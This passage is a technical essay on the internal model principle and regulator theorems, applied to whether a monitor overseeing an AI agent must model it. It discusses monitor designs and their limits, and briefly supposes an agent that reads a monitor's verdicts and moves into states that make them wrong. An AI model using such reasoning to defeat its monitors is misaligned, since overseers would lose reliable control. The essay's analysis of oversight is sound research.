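4. The polynomials dP and nQ belong to the plant, and small changes in the plant can move their roots away from those of m. To guarantee the cancellation for an uncertain plant, m must divide dC, the controller's own denominator.

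For the room, nQ is 1 and dP is s + 1. The controller u = −9x has dC = 1, so the transformed error is 1/(s + 1 + 9b) times 1/s. The factor 1/s remains and produces a constant error of 1/(1 + 9b), which is 0.1 when b = 1. The integral controller has dC = s, which cancels the 1/s. The growing disturbance has the transform 1/s², so the integral controller cancels only one factor of 1/s and a constant error remains.

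One copy can serve references and disturbances together. In an example from the same notes, the plant is 1/(s − 1), which runs away if left alone. The references are constants, and the disturbances are constants plus sine waves of frequency 1. A single factor s covers both kinds of constant, so m = s(s² + 1), and the controller is

(6s³ + 9s² + 11s + 4) / (s(s² + 1))

The denominator holds only the exosystem's dynamics. The designer used the plant to choose the four numbers in the numerator, but they needn't be exactly right. If the control is half as strong as the designer assumed, the loop is still stable and the error still goes to zero. At a fifth of the assumed strength, the loop becomes unstable and the error is no longer guaranteed to go to zero.

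### A model of the exosystem, without a model of the plant

Like the cruise control without a speedometer, direct cancellation (u = −d) relies on a stored fact about the plant, because the full formula is u = −d/b and the controller assumes b is 1. It contains no dynamics, since it reads d from a sensor instead of generating it. The integral controller (u = −9x − 16z) contains the rule by which d evolves, and it brings the error to zero for either value of b.

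*Output regulation and internal model principle* gives the general form of direct cancellation. In the notation above, with D = 0, the designer solves

ΠS = AΠ + BΓ + E, 0 = CΠ + F

for the matrices Π and Γ, and the controller applies u = K(x − Πv) + Γv. For the room, Π is 0 and Γ is −1/b. The exosystem's matrix S appears in the designer's equations, but the running controller keeps only fixed multipliers, and their values depend on the plant.

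The theorem requires a model of the exosystem, not of the plant. Its guarantee is meant to hold despite errors about the plant. People who cite it as proof that a controller must model the system it controls confuse the plant with the exosystem. If an AI agent is the plant, the linear theorem gives no reason to model the agent.

The designer still has to know something about the plant. In the room example, the integral controller works for every positive b, but if b is negative, a command to cool warms the room and the error keeps growing. Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen split a robust controller into a part that contains the internal model and a part that stabilises the loop. If the plant is already stable and the exosystem has finitely many states, the second part is unnecessary. If the plant is unstable and its state is not measurable, they stabilise it with an *observer*, which runs a copy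 of the plant's equations to estimate the state. So many real controllers do contain a plant model, but they use it for stability, and the theorem does not imply that stabilising a plant always requires one.

The plant must also be able to transmit the kind of signal that the exosystem produces. *Characteristics of Feedback Control Systems IV* gives the example of a plant with transfer function (s − z)/(s − 1)². If z is 0, a constant control has no lasting effect on the output, so no controller can cancel a constant disturbance while keeping the loop stable.

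Lin and Huang (2024), in *Data-Driven Output Regulation via Internal Model Principle*, show that little of this knowledge has to come from a ready-made plant model. They assume that the exosystem's S is known but all the plant's matrices are unknown. The designer builds the internal model from S and records states, controls and the exosystem's signal during a learning phase. An algorithm then computes the multipliers by repeatedly solving linear equations. For a system as small as the room, each round has seven unknowns in their first algorithm, and three in their improved algorithm after its first round. They still assume that some control can stabilise the plant and that the plant transmits the exosystem's signals.

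### What fails without each condition

When regulation need not be robust to changes in the plant, the plant may supply the model. A water tank that doesn't leak follows ẋ = b·u, where x is now the level and u the inflow. The control u = 9(r − x) brings the level exactly to any constant target r. The controller needs no integrator because the tank itself accumulates water. *The Internal Model Principle* (Żak, 2018) states the condition for a fixed plant in terms of the product dP·dC, so either factor can contain the reference's dynamics. *Internal Models in Regulation, Stabilization, and Tracking* (González and Antsaklis, 1989) says that in this case the model is a property of the controller and plant together, whereas in robust regulation it is a property of the controller.

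In the tank example, halving b does no harm, but a small leak, so that ẋ = −0.1x + u, makes the level settle about 0.011 too low for a target of 1. Even without a leak, drawing off one unit of water per unit of time leaves the level about 0.11 too low. The tank's own accumulation handles constant targets but not constant outflows. To correct for a constant outflow, m would have to divide nQ·dC, and here neither nQ nor dC contains the factor s.

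The demand for exactly zero error matters just as much. With u = −999x and no internal model, the room settles at an error of 0.001, provided the equipment tolerates such a high gain. An imperfect copy also keeps the error small. If the integrator leaks slowly, following ż = −0.01z + x, the error for d = 1 is about 0.0006, which is negligible in a room but not zero. *Approximate robust output regulation of boundary control systems* (2017) notes that the theorem tolerates only rather specific changes in the controller's copy, because the copy has to be exact. The theorem therefore imposes no requirement on an overseer that only has to keep errors within a margin.

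The controller doesn't need a model of signals that die out, either. If d is e^(−t), the room returns to its target with u = 0, as any stable system would.

A controller can contain the right model and still fail if the loop is unstable. In Żak's example, the plant is 1/(s + 2) and its output must follow a steadily rising target. A single integrator leaves a constant error of 2. A double integrator, 1/s², contains the required model, but the error oscillates with growing amplitude. Changing the controller to (s + 1)/s² keeps the same internal model and makes the loop stable.

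Robust regulation requires feedback from the regulated variable itself or from measurements that determine it. González and Antsaklis call a variable "readable" if the measurements determine it. If a thermometer reads 0.2 degrees too high, integral action holds the room 0.2 degrees too cold, and a better internal model would not correct the error.

The guarantee does not cover errors in the controller's model of the exosystem. To cancel a sine wave of frequency 1, a designer can replace the room controller's integral term 16/s with 16s/(s² + 1). If the real frequency is 1.1, an oscillation of about 0.012 degrees remains, compared with about 0.1 under u = −9x. Against a constant disturbance, the new controller leaves an error of 0.1, no better than u = −9x, because it models the wrong kind of signal. Bin and colleagues explain that the regulators of the 1970s could not handle an uncertain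 exosystem, and that researchers later developed adaptive controllers for this purpose.

In a linear system, the control that cancels a sine wave is a sine wave of the same frequency, whatever the plant's parameters are, so the designer can choose the internal model from knowledge of the exosystem alone. Suppose the disturbance enters the room as d³, with d = sin t. The control must then cancel sin³ t, which equals (3 sin t − sin 3t)/4 and so contains a frequency of 3 that the exosystem never produces. A controller that models only frequency 1 leaves a ripple of about 0.024 degrees. Bin and colleagues conclude that, for nonlinear plants, the internal model has to reproduce the control that holds the error at zero, and that this control depends on the plant as well as the exosystem. The designer in this example would have to know that the plant cubes the disturbance to choose the right model.

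## The internal model principle for systems in general, applied to an overseer

The linear theorem does not cover an AI agent and its overseer, because both move in separate steps and work with rules, counters and text, which no weighted sum of states describes. In *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, Wonham (1976) proved a version for abstract automata, which are machines with a set of states and a rule for moving between them. This version doesn't assume linearity, distances or rates of change, and Wonham restates it in the 2018 note using only sets and functions. If any version of the principle applies to overseers in general, it should be this one.

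### Four conditions

The total system consists of the exosystem, the controller and the plant. A total state x lists the states of all three, and α(x) is the total state one step later. The exosystem changes by its own rule, αE. The controller's part of x is γ(x). The target set K contains every total state in which the error is zero. For simplicity, Wonham assumes there are finitely many total states.

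The theorem has four conditions:

- *Internal stability.* From any starting state, the total system enters a set X* after some number of steps and never leaves it. X* contains exactly one total state for each exosystem state, and it moves in step with the exosystem.
- *Perfect regulation.* Every state in X* belongs to K, so the error is zero once the system has settled.
- *Error feedback.* Outside signals drive the controller only when the system is off target. In symbols, if x and x′ are both in K and γ(x) = γ(x′), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(x′)).
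- *Detectability.* Two different states in X* never produce the same sequence of controller states γ(x), γ(α(x)), γ(α(α(x))) and so on.

K and X* differ because a system can be on target at one step and off target at the next. For example, a stopped clock is in K twice a day, when it shows the right time, but it does not stay in K.

The name "error feedback" is confusing because the condition describes a controller that does not respond to the outside world while the error is zero. The forum post *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* explains that, as in the linear theorem, the error is the controller's only input, so at zero error the controller's current state alone determines its next state. Wonham quotes Mark Twain's memory of a Mississippi pilot who taught him to steer by the shape of the river in his head and ignore the one before his eyes.

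Whether detectability holds depends partly on which exosystem states we count as distinct. If the difference between two states never affects the controller, we can treat them as a single state, and the condition then holds for the simplified exosystem.

### Three conclusions and their proof

Under these conditions, Wonham draws three conclusions:

1. There is exactly one rule αC for the controller's states such that αC(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in K.
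2. On X*, this rule copies the dynamics of the exosystem.
3. The copy is faithful, meaning that different states in X* have different controller states.

To construct the rule, take a controller state c and a total state x in K with γ(x) = c. (The theorem considers only controller states that occur somewhere in K.) Let αC(c) be γ(α(x)). There may be several such x, but error feedback guarantees that they all give the same value. No other rule would satisfy the equation, because every c has at least one such x.

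Under perfect regulation, X* lies inside K, so the equation holds throughout X*. The system also stays in X*, so the equation holds at every later step. After the whole system runs for n steps, the controller is therefore in the same state as if it had run alone for n steps. Since X* moves in step with the exosystem, the controller does too.

To prove the last conclusion, suppose two different states x and x′ in X* had the same controller state c. The rule αC produces only one sequence of controller states from c, so x and x′ would share that sequence forever. Detectability rules this out, so the controller has at least as many states as the exosystem.

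The proof is short because the conditions are strong. A reader of the forum post objected that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. Detectability matches total states with sequences of controller states, and error feedback matches those sequences with single controller states, so total states match controller states. The post's author replied, "That sounds about right", and added that the interesting part is Wonham's claim that real controllers meet these conditions when they work. The theorem likewise applies to overseers only if the conditions hold.

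### A source with three states

Suppose a source cycles through the states 1, 2 and 3 in order, one per step. Each state has a different correct answer, and any other answer from the overseer is an error.

A *lookup overseer* reads the source's state at every step and looks up the answer in a table. It has no memory, so it has only one internal state. It is always right, and it contains no copy of the source. Its table lists the answer for each state but not which state comes next, so it would still be right if the source ran backwards. In Wonham's terms, detectability fails because the overseer's internal state is the same whatever the source does.

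A *blind overseer* cannot read the source. It receives a signal only when its answer was wrong, and otherwise has to work out the next answer from its own state. Three different answers require three internal states, and these have to follow one another in the same order as the source's. One rule that works is to move to the next state after a right answer and stay put after a wrong one:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
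|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Blind overseer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Answer | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right |

From any starting state, this overseer gives at most two wrong answers. After that it receives no signal and stays synchronized with the source by running on its own. All four of Wonham's conditions hold, and X* consists of the three total states in which the two numbers agree. But the copy is valid for only one source. If the source ran backwards, the blind overseer would be wrong every second time.

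Having fewer possible answers would not make the copy smaller. Suppose states 1 and 2 call for "pass" and state 3 for "block". The lookup overseer now needs one bit of information per step. The blind overseer still needs three states, because it has to keep repeating the sequence pass, pass, block, and a two-state machine that runs alone repeats itself after at most two steps.

### Robustness as a reason for error feedback

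Wonham's second assertion derives error feedback, so far an assumption, from robustness, as the linear theorem does. Wonham assumes that the exosystem, the controller and the plant each have a parameter that can change independently, and that internal stability, perfect regulation and detectability hold for every combination of values. Wonham then adds a "crucial" assumption, *rich parameter perturbation*, which means that for each exosystem state, changing the exosystem's parameter can move the exosystem to any of its states, and changing the plant's parameter can do the same for the plant.

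The controller's next state is F(e, p, c), where e, p and c are the present states of the exosystem, plant and controller. In a settled system, c and the controller's next state depend on the controller's own parameter but not on the exosystem's or the plant's. Varying those two parameters takes e and p through every possible value without changing c or F(e, p, c). So whenever regulation is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. This is error feedback, and the internal model follows as before.

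This way of describing change is restrictive because it requires the controller's settled state to stay the same when the plant changes. In the heated room, halving the strength of the control moved the integrator's settled value from 1/16 to 1/8. The scheme can describe that change only by altering the controller's parameter as well.

For an overseer, rich perturbation would mean that any reading might come to accompany any state of the agent. A log line that accompanies a harmless action today might accompany a deletion tomorrow, and the overseer would still have to be right, so it could not use its readings at all. Real overseers face narrower changes. For example, the developer may install a new version of the agent while the log keeps recording commands in the same way. An overseer can be robust to that change and still depend on the log.

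### Which assumption does what

In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Manuel Baltieri, Martin Biehl, Matteo Capucci and Nathaniel Virgo reconstruct the abstract theorem from four assumptions and call the exosystem the environment.

1. The environment receives no input. The plant receives input from the environment and the controller, and the controller receives input from the plant.
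2. From any starting state, the full system eventually enters a set of target states and stays there.
3. Once the system has settled, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
4. Once the system has settled, each environment state occurs in exactly one state of the full system.

Wonham's internal stability combines parts of the second and fourth assumptions. Baltieri and colleagues separate them and obtain two theorems. The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the full settled system, which includes the environment, the plant and the controller itself. Their proof that the controller models the environment requires all four. They consider the theorem about the full system stronger because it assumes less.

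Their definition of a model is looser than Wonham's faithful copy. It requires a structure-preserving map from the settled system's states to the controller's states that leaves no controller state unused. Without a detectability condition, any number of system states can map to the same controller state, so a controller that settles into a single state counts as a model of everything around it.

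Baltieri and colleagues call the third assumption strong and note that many control strategies violate it. Their example is a controller that uses error feedback under noise, with a target that allows a margin. Suppose a thermostat has to keep a draughty room between 64°F and 66°F. At 65.9°F and rising, the room is still on target, but the thermostat has to respond to the reading now to keep it there. Its next state therefore depends on the room even though the error counts as zero.

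Noise has a similar effect on the three-state source. Suppose the source has a one in ten chance of staying where it is at each step. Once the blind overseer has settled, it advances anyway and gives a wrong answer each time the source stays put, so on average one answer in ten is wrong. The lookup overseer is still always right. With a noisy source, no overseer that runs alone while on target can have zero error.

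The fourth assumption is, in the paper's words, "hard to motivate in practice", and a small change to the blind overseer makes it fail. If the overseer also keeps two log files and switches between them after each full cycle of the source, it has six internal states, and source state 1 can occur with either file open. This violates the fourth assumption, although the answers are as good as before and the overseer still contains the three-state cycle. Any lasting memory of the overseer's own, such as a count of past alarms, can have the same effect. The first three assumptions still hold, so the overseer still models the full system.

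### Continuous systems and changing targets

*Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (Sontag, 2003) proves a theorem for nonlinear systems in continuous time that does not assume robustness or a division into plant and controller. The system has state x, one input u and one output y, with ẋ = f(x) + u·g(x) and y = h(x). Suppose that for every input in some class, such as all constants, and from every starting state, x stays bounded and y goes to zero. Then, under the conditions below, a change of coordinates splits the system into two parts. One part receives only y as input and can generate every signal in the class while y is zero.

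The main condition is *signal detection*: the output must reflect sudden changes in the input. More exactly, there is a fixed number r such that, in every state of the system, the r-th derivative of y responds at once to u. A linear system meets this condition unless its output does not depend on the input. Two technical conditions concern vector fields built from f and g. It must be possible to follow each field for all time, and following two of them in either order must lead to the same state. Linear systems meet both conditions. Finally, the exosystem must keep returning close to any state it has been in.

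The theorem requires signal detection because a system whose output is zero for every input regulates perfectly without a model. Sontag notes that engineers would often like to build such a system, for instance a car suspension that doesn't register a bump. The theorem is meant for biology, where organisms often need to notice a change before returning to normal. In a model of how the bacterium *E. coli* responds to chemicals, receptor activity changes with the concentration and then returns to its usual level. The total amount of receptors changes at the rate y, so it acts as an integrator, the internal model for constant signals.

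The signal detection condition distinguishes overseers that prevent harm from those that repair it. Let y be the harm an agent has done. If an overseer blocks every harmful command before it runs, y stays at zero and contains no information about what the agent attempted. The condition then fails, so the theorem does not imply any internal model. If the overseer instead restores files after the agent deletes them, each deletion changes y before the overseer repairs it, which is closer to what the theorem assumes.

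Bianchin and Van Scoy (2024), in *The Internal Model Principle of Time-Varying Optimization*, show how much depends on what a system can measure. Their algorithm has to keep x at the minimum of a function f(x, θ) while the parameter θ changes according to its own rule, θ̇ = s(θ). They assume that f is convex in x, that its gradient changes at a limited rate as x changes, and that θ varies smoothly and stays bounded.

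If the algorithm can measure θ and has the formula for the gradient, a fixed function x = H(θ) is enough whenever the problem is solvable. Like the lookup overseer, the algorithm needs no memory, and its designer doesn't need to know s. An algorithm that receives only the gradient at its current x is in the same position as the blind overseer. Provided that every lasting motion of θ shows in the gradient and that the algorithm is stable when θ is at rest, it tracks the minimum exactly only if it has an internal state that moves as θ does while the gradient is zero.

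A simple case is f = ½(x − θ)² with θ = sin t. An algorithm that measures θ sets x = θ and makes no error. Ordinary gradient descent, ẋ = −9(x − θ), contains a model only of constant signals, so its error keeps oscillating between about −0.11 and 0.11.

Bianchin and Van Scoy also examine inexact models. A bounded mistake in the model leaves a bounded error if θ is constant, but if θ grows steadily, a case their main theorems exclude, even a slight mistake can make the error grow without limit. *Feedback Optimization of Dynamical Systems in Time-Varying Environments* (Bianchin and Van Scoy, 2025) extends the principle to algorithms that steer a plant that has its own dynamics. *Convex Synthesis of First-Order Methods for Time-Varying Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (2026) applies it to the design of methods that work in discrete steps.

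### An overseer as the controller

Suppose first that the agent is the exosystem, as in the forum account of a friendly AI that oversees a far more capable one. If the theorem's conditions held, the friendly AI would need at least as many states as the AI it oversees, and would have to move through them in the same pattern. Taken literally, this would rule out any reliable overseer simpler than the agent it oversees.

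The agent can't be treated as the exosystem once the overseer blocks anything, because nothing may influence an exosystem. Even a monitor that never intervenes influences the agent if the agent can read its verdicts and reacts to them. If the three-state source received the blind overseer's next answer in advance, it could always move to a state that made the answer wrong. The lookup overseer would still be right, because it answers after the source has moved. Wonham's note leaves adaptation and learning as open questions.

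Treating the agent as the plant avoids this problem, since a plant may react to the controller. Wonham's theorem then requires a copy of the dynamics of the outside tasks, prices and news, but not of the agent's dynamics. Baltieri and colleagues' theorem about the full system does include the plant. But suppose an overseer shuts the agent down at the first sign of trouble, every run ends in a shutdown, and a stopped agent counts as on target. The overseer then settles into the single state "stopped". The first three assumptions hold, and this one state counts as a model of the agent and everything else.

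Error feedback is the condition that ordinary monitors most plainly violate. A monitor that reads each command before it runs receives input even when nothing is wrong. Suppose it keeps a suspicion score that two harmless commands would raise by different amounts. Its next state then depends on which command arrives, although the system is on target in both cases. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to such a monitor, however reliable it is.

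There is one exception, because the formal condition requires only that the controller's present state determine its next state. Suppose the lookup overseer writes each reading into memory before it answers. Its memory then cycles through 1, 2, 3 along with the source, and on target each entry determines the next. All four conditions hold, so by the theorem the overseer contains a three-state copy of the source, even though it would stop tracking the source if someone cut the connection between them. This can happen only when the source is perfectly predictable. A language-model agent that works on varied requests doesn't repeat itself this way, so the monitor's last entry doesn't determine the next one.

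Some forms of oversight come close to error feedback. An auditor who hears about an agent's invoices only when a customer complains receives no information while all is well. If the correct handling of invoices changes from month to month and complaints are to stop completely, the auditor's standing instructions have to contain the pattern of those changes. The theorem is useful in this case because it implies two possible remedies, adding that pattern to the instructions or letting the auditor read the invoices.

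Detectability limits what the overseer's copy of the agent would have to include. Two internal states of the agent count as different only if they eventually lead to different states in the overseer. For example, an overseer that records only whether a payment exceeded a limit would need to reproduce the pattern of payments over the limit, but not the reasoning behind them.

Internal stability requires the agent and overseer to settle into a regime where the agent's state determines the overseer's state. An overseer that keeps a permanent record of incidents may never settle this way, because the same agent state can occur with different records. A new version of the agent is also a new exosystem, so an overseer that had copied the old version would have to start again.

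The theorem requires perfect regulation only after the system has settled, and it sets no limit on the errors before then. The blind overseer may give two wrong answers before it finds its place. Those errors do no lasting harm when the source is harmless, but even one is unacceptable when the overseer guards the only copy of the customer records.

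## What counts as containing a model

Under the good regulator theorem's 1970 definition, even an overseer that always stops its agent contains a model. People who quote the theorem usually mean something stronger. Other writers have proposed stricter definitions of a model: a map that respects the dynamics, beliefs that an observer can attribute, shared algorithmic information, and a predictor that the regulator itself can use. They are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, though a stronger definition doesn't always imply a weaker one.

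### Maps between states

For a regulator to count as a model of a system, Conant and Ashby require only that its response be a function of the system's state, r = h(s). Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, describes a golfer who always holds the putter at 63 degrees. The ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the putter's angle. The golfer is an optimal regulator, and the angle counts as a model of the hole's location, although nobody could learn anything about the hole from the angle.

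A stricter definition adds dynamics. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, a system M models a system X if a structure-preserving map μ from X to M leaves no state of M unused. For systems without inputs, μ has to satisfy

μ(next state after x) = next state after μ(x)

Trivial cases arise here too. Suppose a clock hangs in the room where an AI agent runs, and neither affects the other. If we treat the clock and the agent as one system, the function that keeps the clock's state and ignores the agent's satisfies the equation. The clock therefore models the combined system, but its reading carries no information about the agent. Wonham's requirement of a faithful copy is even stricter.

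### The theorem of Virgo and colleagues

Virgo and colleagues define a model as a set of beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute to a regulator. Their environment is everything the regulator interacts with, so an overseer's environment includes the AI agent. Time runs in steps, and nothing is random:

- In internal state x, the regulator takes the action r(x).
- The environment, in state y, responds to an action a by moving to a new state y′ and producing a reading s. In symbols, e(y, a) = (y′, s).
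- The regulator moves to the internal state u(x, s).

The *good set* G contains every pair (x, y) that the observer considers acceptable. It can restrict the environment, as when a room has to stay between 19°C and 25°C, or the regulator, as when an organism has to keep its own body temperature within limits. A *regulating set* R is a nonempty subset of G such that if the present pair is in R, the next one is too. The regulator is good if at least one regulating set exists, so it has to succeed from some starting points, but not necessarily from all.

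Beliefs in this theory are sets of possibilities without probabilities. Suppose somebody knows that the environment's state is in a set B, takes action a and receives reading s. The new state must then be in the set

update(B, a, s) = all y′ for which e(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B

A *belief map* ψ assigns to each internal state x a set ψ(x) of environment states, which the observer takes the regulator to consider possible. It is consistent if, for every x and s,

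update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The condition doesn't require the two sets to be equal, so the regulator may forget some of what it could have inferred. Let φ(x) be the set of all y for which (x, y) is in G. These are the environment states that meet the goal when the regulator is in state x.

For any set R of pairs (x, y), ψ(x) is the set of all y for which (x, y) is in R. By the theorem, R is a regulating set if and only if ψ is consistent, ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x, and ψ(x) is not empty for at least one x. In other words, a regulator is good exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update correctly and always imply that its goal is met.

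The proof matches the conditions one by one:

1. *R is impossible to leave exactly when ψ is consistent.* If y is in ψ(x), then (x, y) is in R. One step later the pair is (u(x, s), y′). It is in R exactly when y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)). The set update(ψ(x), r(x), s) collects these y′ for every y in ψ(x) that produces the reading s. So every pair in R leads to another pair in R exactly when each of these sets is contained in the corresponding ψ(u(x, s)).
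2. *R is not empty exactly when some ψ(x) is not empty*, because R consists of the pairs (x, y) with y in ψ(x).
3. *R lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x*, by the definitions of ψ and φ.

The proof doesn't require linearity, error feedback, or a regulator that observes the environment's full state. It is short because ψ and R contain the same information in different notation.

For example, suppose a thermostat turns the furnace on at readings of 64°F or less, turns it off at 66°F or more, and otherwise leaves it alone. The room warms by one degree per step with the furnace on and cools by one degree per step with it off, and any temperature from 63°F to 67°F is acceptable. The pairs (on, 64), (on, 65), (off, 66) and (off, 65) form a regulating set. An observer can therefore attribute to the thermostat the belief "64 or 65" when it is on and "65 or 66" when it is off. If it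 is on and the next reading is 65, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 65. The thermostat stays on, so its attributed belief is still "64 or 65". The definition allows this loss of information as forgetting.

Another observer could choose the largest regulating set instead. The beliefs would then be "63 to 66" when the thermostat is on and "64 to 67" when it is off, with no change to the thermostat.

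This definition is broader than the one based on μ. Baltieri and colleagues prove that every model defined by μ also gives rise to consistent beliefs. When M is in state m, the observer attributes to it the belief that X is in one of the states that μ translates into m. These beliefs never overlap and don't respond to observations, whereas the thermostat's beliefs overlap at 65 and change with its readings.

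### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop has only one internal state, one action and one possible reading, but it regulates the door, so the theorem applies. The only belief attributed to it is that the world is somewhere in R, and this belief never needs to change because the world can't leave R. The set R may be complicated, but the doorstop contains none of that complexity. Similarly, if an overseer always stops its agent, an observer can attribute to the overseer the permanent belief that the agent is in one of its stopped states.

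Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who searches for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The detective's internal state changes with the evidence, so the beliefs attributed to the detective follow what the detective has found out. They suggest that the difference is how far a regulator is "intertwined" with its environment, but they don't propose a way to measure this. They reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers of regulators should always begin by building a model.

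The observer chooses the boundary between regulator and environment, the goal, and the regulating set. These choices are constrained, because the system's dynamics must fit the beliefs the observer attributes to it. But the environment in the theorem needn't be the one the regulator is actually in. If a monitor would regulate successfully in a simulated office, an observer may interpret it as having a model of that office even while it is running in a hospital.

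The theorem also doesn't cover regulators that occasionally fail. A regulating set guarantees that the system stays in the good set at every future step, so a monitor that misses one harmful action in a thousand has no regulating set if each miss counts as leaving the good set. Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend the theorem to systems with randomness.

### Shared algorithmic information

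Ruffini uses a definition that doesn't depend on an observer's choice of beliefs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, and K(W | R) is the length of the shortest program that prints W when R is available as input. A regulator R contains a model of a world W if K(W | R) is smaller than K(W), so that knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world. The amount saved is the *mutual algorithmic information*

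M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R)

up to a small error term. This definition admits an overseer that passes and blocks commands at random but has an unread copy of the agent's source code on its disk. The overseer shares a great deal of information with the agent and uses none of it.

Ruffini's theorem assumes that the world and the regulator are deterministic programs, each the shortest of its kind, that interact for a fixed number of steps without outside noise. It also assumes a prior probability of about 2⁻ⁿ for a program of n bits. Let Δ be the complexity of the world's output with the regulator off (sending only zeros) minus its complexity with the regulator on. A regulator is good if Δ is positive. For any pair (W, R) that explains the output, the theorem states that

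P(W, R | output) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

where C is a constant. The derivation starts from the probability of a pair given its output x, which is about 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)). By definition, K(W, R) equals K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R). A program for the world is enough to produce the output without regulation, so K(W) is at least about as large as the complexity of that output. Substituting gives an exponent of M(W:R) − Δ − K(R), apart from a constant, and Ruffini drops K(R) because it is never negative.

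Ruffini's conclusion that a large Δ makes a low M(W:R) exponentially unlikely doesn't follow. A regulator can't share more information than it contains, so M(W:R) is at most K(R), apart from a constant. With K(R) restored, the exponent is −Δ − (K(R) − M(W:R)), where the bracketed term is the information in the regulator beyond what it shares. A very short regulator that shares almost nothing therefore does about as well under this bound as a long one that shares everything.

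The bound also applies only to individual pairs of agent and overseer, and there may be very many pairs. Suppose an agent writes an unpredictable log of 1,000 bits unless it receives a stop signal, which makes it write only zeros. An overseer that sends the signal at every step reduces the complexity of the log by nearly 1,000 bits. Its program is only a few bits long, so it shares at most a few bits with the agent. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible logs and an agent for each. Each of these agents, paired with the overseer, has a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, as the theorem allows, but the combined probability of the pairs does not shrink as Δ grows. This contradicts Ruffini's further statement that the probability of M(W:R) falling k bits short of Δ is at most a constant times 2⁻ᵏ.

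In a related example from Ruffini's preprint, the world multiplies its result by whatever the regulator sends. A regulator that sends only zeros makes the output all zeros while sharing almost no information with the world. The preprint acknowledges that comparing one run with the regulator on and one with it off doesn't prove that the regulator and the world share information, and gives this as a reason for the probabilistic theorem.

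The calculation does support the narrower conclusion that, when the lengths of the world's program and the regulator's program are held fixed, each extra bit they share doubles an explanation's probability. This gives anyone who prefers short programs a rule for choosing between explanations, but it does not require a regulator to contain anything. Applying the rule also requires an approximation, because no algorithm can compute K for every string. Ruffini suggests using ordinary software to compress the output produced with the regulator on and the output produced with it off, then comparing the file sizes.

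### Thobani's triviality objection

Thobani argues that neither the good regulator theorem nor the internal model principle gives any evidence that regulators need models. The argument runs as follows:

1. Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists cite these results as proof that good regulators need internal models, often meaning something that can simulate possible futures.
2. Wonham's theorem counts a controller as containing a model if its present state determines its next one and different exosystem states correspond to different controller states. The 1970 definition is weaker, so a system that meets Wonham's meets both.
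3. Some systems meet Wonham's definition but plainly contain no model.
4. A definition that admits such systems is too permissive to support the claim in the first premise.
5. The theorems therefore give no evidence for that claim.

Thobani's first example for the third premise is the suspension spring of a bicycle. The exosystem consists of the height of the ground under the front wheel and the change in that height over the next step. This change halves at every step until it is below 0.1, and then becomes zero. The system is on target when the bicycle is level. Each height compresses the spring to a different length, so the spring's states mirror those of the ground, and all the conditions of Wonham's theorem hold. But the spring mirrors the ground only because the ground is pushing on it, so nobody could remove the spring and use it to forecast the terrain.

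Thobani gives two objections to requiring that the controller keep mirroring the exosystem without being affected by it: people who cite the theorem don't check for this, and a rock on a beach would still qualify. In the example, high and low waves alternate. The first wave either throws the rock up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and the rock stays where it lands. The rock also contains a clock, such as a steady pattern of radioactive emission, that never repeats a state. One group of states consists of "beach at an even tick" and "seabed at an odd tick", and a second group contains all other combinations. The rock is in the first group exactly when the wave is high, although no wave has touched it since the first.

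Thobani says this argument holds whether or not the so-called controller does anything. Probably the best reply is that the internal model principle concerns controllers whose output keeps the error at zero, and the rock controls nothing. In the blind overseer that followed a three-state source, the internal state determined the answer, so relabelling its states would not change what it did, but swapping two of them would make its answers wrong. A definition could require both that the controller keep mirroring the exosystem when cut off from it and that successful regulation depend on this mirroring. The spring would fail the first requirement and the rock the second, while the blind overseer and the integral controller would meet both.

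This reply successfully defends the theorem for controllers that satisfy its conditions, but it doesn't justify citing the theorem for brains, robots or monitors without checking that they satisfy those conditions too.

Thobani proposes that a genuine model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system and that the controller can use to succeed at its task. One formalization is that the controller computes a forecast ŷ of some variable y from its internal state, that its action depends on ŷ, and that it would do worse if ŷ were scrambled. Even this definition admits odd cases, such as an overseer that stops every run whose log exceeds 10 megabytes because long runs often end in damage. The size of the log is a usable predictor of damage, but few people would call it a model of the agent.

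### Predicting only what an outcome is worth

A usable predictor may represent much less than the system that produces the outcomes. The forum post *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that a regulator can choose the best policy if it knows the probability of each outcome under each policy, or even if it knows only each policy's expected value. The post uses this to explain why model-free reinforcement learning, which learns the value of actions by trial and error without learning how the environment works, doesn't conflict with the internal model principle. A reply, apparently by Wentworth, endorses this view of the original theorem and, at least in part, of Wentworth's own version.

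In the earlier example of an agent that asks to delete a folder, passing the command is worth 0.79 on average if the log contains "backup finished" and −17.9 if it contains "backup failed". An overseer that stores only these two values makes the right decision in both cases without representing backups, folders or the agent.

The stored values are useful only while the goal stays the same. If the loss without a backup rises from 20 to 100, passing the deletion after "backup finished" is worth −0.01, so the overseer should block it. The overseer can't work this out from the stored value of 0.79. An overseer whose goals will change needs to keep the probabilities as well, as in Wentworth's repair with a stored summary.

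### Which definition makes the claim interesting

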